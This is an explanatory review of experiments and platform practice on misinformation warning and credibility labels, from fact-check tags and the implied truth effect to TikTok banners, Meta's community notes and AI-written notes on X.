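Most experiments on labels have tested true/false labels, so these are the baseline for comparison. In *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective*, Martel and Rand (2023) reviewed research on warnings on posts that fact-checkers consider inaccurate. They concluded that the warnings make people less likely to believe and share false posts, and that the size of the effect depends on the label's design and on the post.

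Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, combined 21 experiments with 14,133 participants, some of whom saw warnings on a high proportion of the false posts. MIT Sloan (2024) reports that the warnings significantly reduced belief in false posts and sharing of them, even among people who doubted fact-checkers.

### "Disputed" and "Rated false"

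In *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (2021), Clayton, Blair and colleagues compared a vague label with a blunt one. In May 2017 they recruited 2,994 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed most of them nine political headlines, three true and six false, formatted as Facebook posts. One group saw no tags. In the other groups, four of the false headlines were tagged either "Disputed by Snopes.com and PolitiFact" or "Rated false by Snopes.com and PolitiFact".

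| Tag on false headline | Average accuracy rating (1 to 4) | Participants who thought it accurate |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 1.96 | 29% |
| **"Disputed"** | 1.73 | 19% |
| **"Rated false"** | 1.62 | 16% |

The "Disputed" tag lowered the average rating about two-thirds as much as the "Rated false" tag did, a statistically significant difference. Clayton and colleagues suggest that "Disputed" may leave readers unsure how strongly the platform supports the fact-check. Neither tag measurably reduced how willing people said they were to share the headlines.

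The "Disputed" tag names two fact-checking organisations and appeared only on stories they had debunked, so it is not quite a credibility label. The experiment is still a useful comparison of a softer label with a verdict. However, none of the true headlines had a tag, so the experiment can't show whether "Disputed" would do less damage than "Rated false" on a true story.

Some participants also saw a general warning about misleading articles before the headlines. It lowered the average rating of false headlines by 0.08 points and of true ones by 0.12. The warning made people slightly more suspicious of both kinds of headline but didn't help them tell true from false.

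Other tests of mild labels have had weaker results. *Trump, Twitter, and truth judgments* cites Oeldorf-Hirsch and colleagues (2020), who found that "disputed" tags didn't affect the credibility of inaccurate articles and memes. It also cites Sharevski and colleagues (2022), who found that tags on tweets with vaccine misinformation didn't change belief, but covers that readers had to click through did. So a label's visibility can matter as well as its wording.

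### What happens to posts without a label?

When some posts have warnings, readers may assume that the rest have passed a check. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 5,271 people, each of whom rated 12 true and 12 false headlines. In one group, six of the false headlines were tagged "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". The tag modestly reduced belief in those six, but people in this group rated the untagged headlines as more accurate than the control group did. The increase applied to true headlines as well as false ones, so the side effect was not entirely harmful.

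Pennycook and colleagues show mathematically that a perfectly rational reader could infer that a post without a "false" label is more likely to be true. In an invented example, suppose a reader thinks that half of all posts are true and that fact-checkers examine half of all posts without making mistakes. Out of 100 posts, 25 would get a "false" label. Of the other 75, 50 would be true, so the chance that an unlabelled post is true would rise from 50% to 67%. If the fact-checkers also put a "true" label on the 25 posts they had confirmed, only the 50 unchecked posts would have no label, and the chance would return to 50%.

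A second experiment, with 1,568 people, supported this explanation. Participants who saw no labels would consider sharing 29.8% of the false stories, according to MIT News. When some false stories had "FALSE" labels, participants would consider sharing 16.1% of those, but 36.2% of the false stories without a label. The increase for unlabelled stories disappeared, and even reversed slightly, when true stories had "TRUE" labels. Far fewer participants then thought that someone had verified the unlabelled headlines.

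These percentages give a rough break-even point. If f is the share of false stories with a warning, the warnings leave overall sharing of false stories unchanged when:

16.1f + 36.2(1 − f) = 29.8

If the implied truth effect stayed the same size, warnings would increase the overall sharing of false stories when fewer than about 32% of those stories carried one. But the effect would probably shrink if warnings were rare, because readers would have less reason to think that anyone had checked the other stories.

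Clayton and colleagues found no significant implied truth effect. But their estimates of 0.02 and 0.04 points were close to the 0.03 points that Pennycook and Rand reported in 2017, and their sample was too small to detect an effect of that size.

The same effect could lead readers to trust events that people doubted but that a wording score missed. The platform couldn't fix this by adding "TRUE" labels, because a wording score doesn't confirm that anything is true.

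### Labels that report other people's doubts

Bhuiyan and colleagues had a similar problem when they developed NudgeCred. Their first version highlighted questioned tweets in yellow and dimmed tweets from unreliable outlets, but had no green grade. In a two-week pilot with 52 people, dimming reduced average credibility from 0.51 to 0.43, but the yellow highlight raised it from 0.67 to 0.71.

One participant said in an interview that the yellow tweets seemed "more accurate than things that I normally read". Bhuiyan and colleagues concluded that people couldn't tell where yellow ranked without a better grade to compare it with. They added a green "Reliable" highlight and tested the new version on 430 people, balanced by political party. Each participant rated nine tweets on bias, fairness, accuracy, completeness and trustworthiness, and the credibility score was the average of the five ratings.

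| NudgeCred grade | Credibility without labels | Credibility with labels | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reliable (green)** | 0.62 | 0.67 | +0.16 |
| **Questionable (yellow)** | 0.58 | 0.55 | −0.07 |
| **Unreliable (dimmed)** | 0.46 | 0.37 | −0.30 |

The yellow label now worked as intended, but its effect was small. It is the closest of these labels to "Many people discussing this report are unsure of it", because it gives the number of questions and quotes one. By comparison, "Disputed" lowered belief by 0.26 standard deviations in Clayton and colleagues' experiment, and "Rated false" lowered it by 0.38. Those tags were on fabricated stories, while the yellow label was on tweets from mainstream outlets. Many of those tweets were probably accurate, so a small effect is preferable there.

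The dimmed tweets had the largest effect, but they also carried the bluntest message, a note that the source was "considered unreliable" because it promoted, for example, conspiracy theories or rumours. The people who compiled the list had made this judgment about the outlet in advance.

With labels, the gap in credibility between the "Reliable" and "Unreliable" tweets grew from 0.16 to 0.30. Bhuiyan and colleagues sorted the tweets by outlet and replies and didn't check whether each one was true, so the larger gap may not mean that readers got better at telling true tweets from false ones. If a dimmed tweet was accurate, the label moved readers in the wrong direction. The study also didn't measure sharing.

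Twelve other people then used NudgeCred on their own Twitter feeds for five days. Seven noticed the yellow label most, but seven also doubted that questions in the replies were a fair test of credibility. One said that Fox News followers rarely question its reports while New York Times readers are more sceptical, so the Times would get more yellow labels. Another tended to assume that tweets with no colour were valid, an example of the implied truth effect.

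### What do wrong labels do?

A wording score would make many mistakes, so its labels need to be fairly harmless when they are wrong. *The Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators on the Detection and Spread* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested both right and wrong labels. Its "credibility indicators" were true/false labels, because each was a prediction that a story was real or fake.

In the first experiment, 538 people each judged ten short news stories about COVID-19, half of them false on average. They gave a first answer, saw how earlier participants had judged the story, and then gave a final answer. Two of the three groups also saw a program's prediction, either alongside the story or after their first answer. The program was right about 75% of the stories, but participants didn't know when it was wrong.

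Correct predictions increased participants' accuracy by about 0.16 standard deviations, and incorrect ones reduced it. Across all the stories, the predictions had no clear benefit, partly because incorrect predictions, though less common, each reduced accuracy by more than a correct one increased it. Based on the published test statistics, differences between the groups accounted for about 2.5% of the variation in accuracy when the program was wrong, but only 0.6% when it was right.

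The second experiment, with 1,098 people, added pictures to the stories and had similar results, although the imbalance was smaller (2.2% against 1.5%). Discernment also rose when the predictions were right and fell when they were wrong. Sharing barely changed in either experiment. The one significant improvement was a wider gap between people's willingness to share real news and fake news, and it appeared only when they saw a correct prediction after forming their own view.

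People changed their answers mainly when the AI disagreed with them. Lu and colleagues suspect that people took disagreement as a sign that the AI had information they lacked. Readers would often have information that a wording score lacks, because they can consider whether a story is plausible, while the score comes from a program that only counts words.

A later study, *Understanding the Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators When People Are Influenced* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025), tested AI labels on health headlines shown with judgments from earlier participants and from someone presented as an expert. When the AI was always right, participants became better at telling true news from false and less willing to share false news. In another experiment, the AI was right 80% of the time for one group and 55% for another, and its mistakes misled people, who couldn't tell which predictions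 to trust. Overall, the AI influenced people more than the expert did. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* estimates from earlier experimental data that the average person gives an AI prediction as much weight as the judgments of three to six other people.

Wrong labels from other sources also mislead readers. According to a summary of *Fake Claims of Fake News*, warning people accurately after they had read a false story only slightly helped them discard it, while wrong warnings about authentic news significantly reduced its credibility and led people to reject facts. The review *Belief in False Information* (2026) cites research in which users trusted a flag even when it was inaccurate.

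### ChatGPT's four ratings

Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, tested labels with more than two grades. They recruited 1,000 people, who rated 21 political headlines from 0 to 10 for accuracy and for how likely they would be to share them. Hoq and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of four conditions:

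- **Control.** Headlines had no credibility feedback.
- **GroundNews.** Headlines had a label from GroundNews, which classifies the political leaning of news.
- **Reversed GroundNews.** Headlines had the opposite political label.
- **ChatGPT.** Headlines had ChatGPT's assessment, which was "accurate", "somewhat accurate", "unverified" or "inaccurate".

Of ChatGPT's four ratings, only "unverified" is a credibility label. The others are verdicts, although "somewhat accurate" is a hedged one.

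Participants gave the highest accuracy scores to headlines that ChatGPT rated accurate and the lowest to those it rated inaccurate. The test statistic implies that ChatGPT's rating accounted for about a third of the variation in perceived accuracy.

The label may not account for all of that third. ChatGPT assessed the headlines itself, so the ones it called inaccurate may have looked less plausible even without the label. Comparing each headline with the same headline in the control group would separate the label's effect from the headline's own plausibility. Hoq and colleagues mention further models in which "credible" ratings raised perceived accuracy and "inaccurate" ones lowered it, but they don't publish the figures.

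All three kinds of feedback also raised average perceived accuracy above the control group's. GroundNews labels raised it most, with ChatGPT close behind, although the paper's title puts AI ahead of institutions. The title fits better with two other results, that ChatGPT increased willingness to share more than the GroundNews labels did and that its effects were more consistent across political groups. Likes, shares and comments, which Hoq and colleagues varied at random, had no significant effect.

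The reversed labels were wrong by design and weren't about accuracy, but they still made headlines seem more accurate on average. Perhaps any official-looking label makes a headline seem vetted. The yellow highlight in NudgeCred's pilot had a similar effect, so a platform shouldn't assume that a mild warning will lower belief.

Hoq and colleagues don't report discernment, so we can't tell from the average alone whether a higher score is an improvement. It is if most of the headlines were true, but it's a problem if people came to believe false ones.

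### Do vaguer labels spare true posts?

Evidence from "Disputed" and the yellow highlight suggests that vaguer labels reduce belief less. A vaguer label helps only if it reduces the harm to wrongly labeled true posts by a larger proportion than it reduces the benefit on false ones. If "Disputed" did two-thirds as much good as "Rated false" on false posts and two-thirds as much harm on true ones, the platform would still need the same share of its labels to be right to do more good than harm.

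None of these experiments tested that directly, because none put both a vague label and a verdict on the same true posts. The nearest recent comparison is *Label, Debunk, or Nudge?* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on health misinformation with 123 participants. It compared AI that makes the decision, by labelling or debunking a claim, with AI that only nudges the reader. It did not compare graded labels with true/false ones, and its sample was so small that it could reliably detect only large differences.

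The experiments also didn't test labels based on a score that estimates perceived credibility from a post's wording, though two came close. NudgeCred's yellow label depended on question marks in replies, which had no weight in Mitra's model. In their 2022 experiments, Lu and colleagues used a naive Bayes classifier, a type that usually works from word counts, but trained it to predict whether stories were true.

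Pointing out manipulative wording might reduce belief in true posts less than a general warning does. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, people who read a full briefing on misinformation tactics rated the believability of false claims at 2.80 out of 7, compared with 3.03 among people who had no briefing. Ratings of true claims were almost the same in both groups, at 5.08 and 5.09. But the briefing came before the claims and wasn't attached to any of them, so a label on a single post might work differently, especially if the post is true but emotionally worded, like an eyewitness's account of an attack.

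### Does political leaning change the response?

In several experiments, political leaning made little difference. Bhuiyan and colleagues found that NudgeCred's effects didn't depend on party, political cynicism or distrust of the media. Clayton and colleagues found that people mostly didn't resist tags on stories that suited their politics, contrary to what the researchers had expected. The one difference by political leaning was that "Rated false" reduced belief in anti-Trump stories more among people who disapproved of Trump (by 0.41 points) than among those who approved (by about 0.18), even though the stories suited the first group's politics.

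Other studies did find political differences. NYU Tandon's *Researchers find that red-flagging misinformation could slow the spread of fake news* (2020) reports that warnings reduced people's intention to share false headlines, but the size of the effect varied with political affiliation. In Hoq and colleagues' experiment, GroundNews labels worked well on headlines that matched a participant's politics but poorly on others, and they were less persuasive to conservatives. ChatGPT's ratings had more even effects, although liberals reacted most strongly to negative ones.

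Political preference may also influence sharing more when a rating is vague. Participants in the ChatGPT group generally preferred to share headlines from their own side, especially when the ratings were ambiguous. Hoq and colleagues report that people were nearly twice as likely to share a "somewhat accurate" headline if it matched their politics.

A mild label failed most clearly on claims that people already had strong opinions about. In *Trump, Twitter, and truth judgments*, 1,078 people rated four of Donald Trump's false posts about fraud in the 2020 election, with or without Twitter's "disputed" tags. The tags didn't reduce belief among the 290 Trump voters. Those who knew a lot about politics believed the posts slightly more when the tags were present, but this difference was only marginally significant after correction for multiple tests. The researchers are more confident that the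 tags failed than that they backfired.

Familiarity may explain why "Disputed" worked in one experiment and failed in the other. Clayton and colleagues think many of their participants hadn't seen the false headlines before, which would have made the headlines easier to debunk. But Trump's voters had heard the fraud claims repeatedly and knew that his opponents rejected them, so a "disputed" tag probably told them little new. Breaking news is more like the unfamiliar headlines, at least in the first few hours, unless it fits a story people already believe.

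## What happened when platforms and tools used labels of this kind?

In April 2014, three years before Mitra's thesis, Gupta, Kumaraguru and colleagues released *TweetCred*, a Chrome extension that put a credibility score beside every tweet in a user's Twitter feed. By the end of July, 1,127 people had used it and it had displayed about 5.4 million scores, most of them within six seconds.

### TweetCred's scores from 1 to 7

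TweetCred scored each tweet from 1 (low credibility) to 7 (high credibility), using 45 features of the tweet, its author and its links. Only a few features, such as swearing, emotional words and pronouns, concerned word choice, and none of those was among the ten most important. The top feature was whether the tweet contained "via", which people often use to credit a source, and the next three measured length.

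Users could click to agree or disagree with a score. They did so 1,273 times, about once for every 4,300 scores, and disagreed 60% of the time. In about four out of five disagreements, the user wanted a higher score. Gupta and colleagues point out that people are more likely to respond when a score surprises them, so users as a whole may have disagreed less often. They also report that 63% of responses either agreed with the score or differed by no more than two points. That is a generous test on a seven-point scale, because a tool that always displayed 4 would pass it for every tweet except those a user would rate 1 or 7.

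One user complained that "People who I follow, who I know are credible" got low ratings. The training data probably explains this. Crowd workers had rated tweets about disasters and attacks, and Gupta and colleagues ranked any tweet without information about the event below even those that workers found "definitely incredible". A friend's joke would therefore tend to score lower than an implausible rumour about a tornado. Gupta and colleagues found that tweets about three later crises did score higher than a random sample. They accept that some tweets, such as those that don't try to convey facts, perhaps shouldn't be scored.

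Of the 67 survey respondents, 81% said they might like to use TweetCred in their daily lives. But Gupta and colleagues measured only whether users liked the tool and agreed with its scores. They didn't test whether the scores changed what people believed or shared, or whether low-scoring tweets were more often false.

### Twitter's three categories

In May 2020, Twitter announced its own labels for tweets about COVID-19. 9to5Mac quotes the company's definitions of three kinds of claim:

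- **Misleading.** Experts, such as public health authorities, have confirmed that the claim is false or misleading.
- **Disputed.** The claim's accuracy, truthfulness or credibility is "contested or unknown".
- **Unverified.** The claim could be true or false, and nobody has confirmed it at the time of sharing.

The labels "disputed" and "unverified" mean that a claim is in doubt, not that it is false. According to The Express Tribune, Nick Pickles, Twitter's public policy director, said the company was "reflecting the debate, rather than stating the outcome" and wasn't waiting for a third party to make a firm decision.

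Engadget reported that Twitter at first took no action on unverified claims, so the category that best fits breaking news had no label. Twitter's definition of "disputed" also covered both claims that people were arguing about and claims that nobody could yet settle, although readers may respond to the two differently.

Twitter's labels linked to a page compiled by its staff or to an outside source, and that page could contain a verdict even though the label did not. When Twitter labelled Donald Trump's tweet about mail-in ballots, the link led to a page saying that fact-checkers had found no evidence connecting such ballots with fraud, according to Good Morning America. Trump's supporters could reasonably see that as a ruling on whether the tweet was true.

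### TikTok's "unverified content" prompt

TikTok labeled videos whose fact-checks were inconclusive. In *New prompts to help people consider before they share* (Hernandez, 2021), the company said it removed videos that fact-checkers at Agence France-Presse had confirmed to be false. If the checkers couldn't reach a conclusion, which can happen while events are unfolding, TikTok might stop recommending the video. From February 2021, it also put a banner on such videos and notified their creators.

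TikTok's banner read "Caution: video flagged for unverified content", according to Northeastern University. Anyone who tried to share a flagged video had to choose between "cancel" and "share anyway". Tubefilter (2021) reported that in TikTok's own test, viewers shared these videos at a 24% lower rate and likes fell by 7%.

The prompt interrupted sharing but not liking, so the smaller fall in likes may better reflect the effect of the banner alone. Neither figure measures whether people believed the videos less. Some of the videos may have been true, so the fall in sharing was not necessarily a benefit.

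Abril (2021) reported that social media experts wanted to know what counted as "unsubstantiated content". TikTok defined it as videos that fact-checkers had reviewed but couldn't validate. The label could therefore cover claims that couldn't be labeled true or false, but only after a fact-checker had tried to check the video.

### Comments that express disbelief

Facebook is the clearest documented case of a platform using wording to find doubtful posts, although it used the wording of readers' comments. Facebook's *How People Help Fight False News* (2018) lists phrases of disbelief in comments as one signal, along with user reports and a page's history of spreading false news. A program combined these signals to estimate how likely a fact-checker was to call a post false, and Facebook used the estimate to decide which posts to send to fact-checkers.

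The program used signs of how credible people found a post to predict whether it would be judged true or false. User reports alone couldn't trigger a fact-check, because people also report posts they merely disagree with. "There are no clean signals about false news," said Antonia Woodford, a Facebook product manager.

Research on tweets suggests how weak this signal can be. *Modeling and Measuring Expressed (Dis)belief in (Mis)information* used a language model to classify comments on claims that were true, mixed or false:

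| Claim | Comments expressing disbelief | Comments expressing belief |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | 12% | 26% |
| **Mixed** | 14% | 21% |
| **False** | 15% | 20% |

If half of all claims were false, one randomly chosen comment expressing disbelief would raise the chance that a claim was false from 50% to only 56%. Counting many comments would give a stronger signal if commenters judged independently, but they often read and answer one another.

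In a small test in 2017, Facebook also tried showing readers' disbelief directly, by moving comments containing the word "fake" to the top of the discussion for some users. Gizmodo's *Facebook’s Latest Bright Idea to Fight Hoaxes* reports that such comments then appeared first under stories from the BBC, The New York Times and The Guardian. A hostile reader could cast doubt on legitimate journalism with a single word. Facebook ended the test.

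*Helping Fact-Checkers Identify False Claims Faster* (Silverman, 2019) describes a later pilot in which Facebook would send posts flagged as suspicious to paid community reviewers before they reached fact-checkers. The reviewers would look for other sources that supported or contradicted the main claim. If a post said that a celebrity had died, for example, they might find a report that the celebrity was performing later that day. Fact-checkers would see these findings but make the final decision. Some CREDBANK raters also looked events up, but they were not required to.

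In April 2025, Meta still used disbelief in comments as a signal of possible misinformation outside the United States, according to Meta's *How fact-checking works*. Posts that its technology predicted to be misinformation could temporarily appear lower in people's feeds before anyone reviewed them. Readers' doubts could therefore help reduce a post's reach without a label giving the reason.

In its descriptions of the program, Meta doesn't mention hedges, boosters or emotional language in the posts themselves. It also doesn't say how much weight the program gives to disbelief or how often the program flags true posts, so outsiders can't tell whether the signal works well.

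### Meta replaces fact-checkers with notes

On 7 January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its US fact-checking programme and adopt notes written by users (PBS NewsHour, *Meta says it will follow X, replace fact-checking with community notes*, 2025). Under the old programme, independent organisations investigated and rated claims. A "false" rating cut a post's future views by more than 80% on average, according to Lyons (*Hard Questions*, 2018). A note doesn't reduce a post's reach, as Mündges points out (*Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, 2026).

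The two systems also differ greatly in scale. By September 2026, Meta had published more than 50,000 notes in the US in about a year and a half, or roughly 90 a day. In the European Union, where fact-checking continued, it put fact-check labels on 49.3 million pieces of content in 2025, about 135,000 a day. Mündges thinks the main reason is that software copies a fact-check label onto duplicates of a post, but each duplicate needs its own note.

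By contrast, a Meta spokesperson told Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, that the company labels twice as many posts a day with notes as it did under the US fact-checking programme. This is hard to reconcile with the European figures unless the US programme was far smaller than the European one or Meta left out the automatically labelled copies.

Notes also go to different posts than fact-checks do. Mantzarlis found notes on 3.0% of the Instagram posts that AFP's US bureau had fact-checked since April 2025, and on 20.5% of the X posts. In a review of the 2026 midterm elections, Mantzarlis found that Meta's notes appeared on politicians' posts but weren't always fact-checks.

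In September 2026, Meta began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries. It did not make the notes public, and it kept its fact-checkers there. The Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's content decisions, urged the company not to treat notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking, partly because notes often rely on it. Mündges adds that Meta hasn't said what test result would persuade it to keep the fact-checkers.

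### How X selects notes, and what they do

X's Community Notes, the model for Meta's version, began as a pilot in 2021. An algorithm estimates each contributor's viewpoint from their past ratings, then selects notes to display that are rated helpful by people who usually disagree. A note that one side likes and the other dislikes is not displayed, even if it has more votes in total than one that is. A note needs about ten ratings before it can appear.

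A Community Note on X is not quite a credibility label, because its writer often judges whether the post is true. Readers see that judgment, even though X itself doesn't rule on the post's truth.

Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, summarise outside research on its effects in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026). Allen and colleagues found that 97% of the notes they examined about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. Drolsbach and colleagues found that people trusted notes tailored to a post more than generic misinformation flags. This is a problem for labels based on wording, because a program that counts hedges has no evidence about the claim to use in an explanation.

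Notes also slow the spread of misleading posts. Slaughter and colleagues found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, while Chuai and colleagues put the average reduction in spread at 62%. Notes help less when they appear late. For a hypothetical post that gets 70% of its reposts before the note appears, a 46% drop in the rest would reduce the total by only 14%.

### Notes written by AI

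Since September 2025, X has allowed AI programs to propose notes, although people still decide which ones appear. A year later, the number of notes shown each day had risen by 86%. In June 2026, one program, SpaceXAI's Community Writer, produced 52% of the notes that X displayed. Among posts with a displayed note, 42% had notes proposed only by AI and 30% had notes proposed only by people.

The system uses readers' doubts to find posts. Users can formally request a note, but X also counts replies such as "@grok is this true?" One such signal can put a post in the largest of four lists that X supplies to AI writers. Over four weeks, that list contained 682,889 posts, including 73% of those that eventually got a displayed note from a human writer. Half of the posts were more than three hours old when they reached the list, but a tenth reached it within nine minutes of being posted.

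The Community Writer then uses another program to discard posts that are unlikely to get a helpful note. One of the program's inputs is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a post's text. Its other inputs include likes, replies and the author's history. The embedding is a documented use of the wording of posts, but it captures topic as well as style, so its use doesn't show that hedges or emotional words affect which posts are discarded.

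That program estimates whether people with different viewpoints will approve a note about the post. It does not predict whether the post is true or whether people will find it credible. It could therefore lead the AI to skip a false claim on a divisive subject, because raters would be unlikely to agree on any correction. On the largest list, it discarded 83% of posts, and coverage of posts with human-written notes fell from 73% to 56%.

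Adding more AI-written notes doesn't solve the problem of getting raters to agree. Miller and colleagues report that even among human-written notes with enough ratings or a settled status, only 10.4% were rated helpful and 9.0% unhelpful, which left about four-fifths without a verdict.

In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) describes two obstacles to using AI notes during the US elections. Many state and local government websites block bots, so DiResta's program often had to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to publish what officials had already said. Accurate notes could then fail to get enough support from both sides.

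Influencers claimed that officials had rigged the count against Spencer Pratt in the Los Angeles mayoral election, citing screenshots taken while the Associated Press was updating its results. The Associated Press, California's governor and law enforcement officials disputed the claim, and fact-checkers responded quickly. People and AI programs proposed Community Notes, but X displayed none of them.
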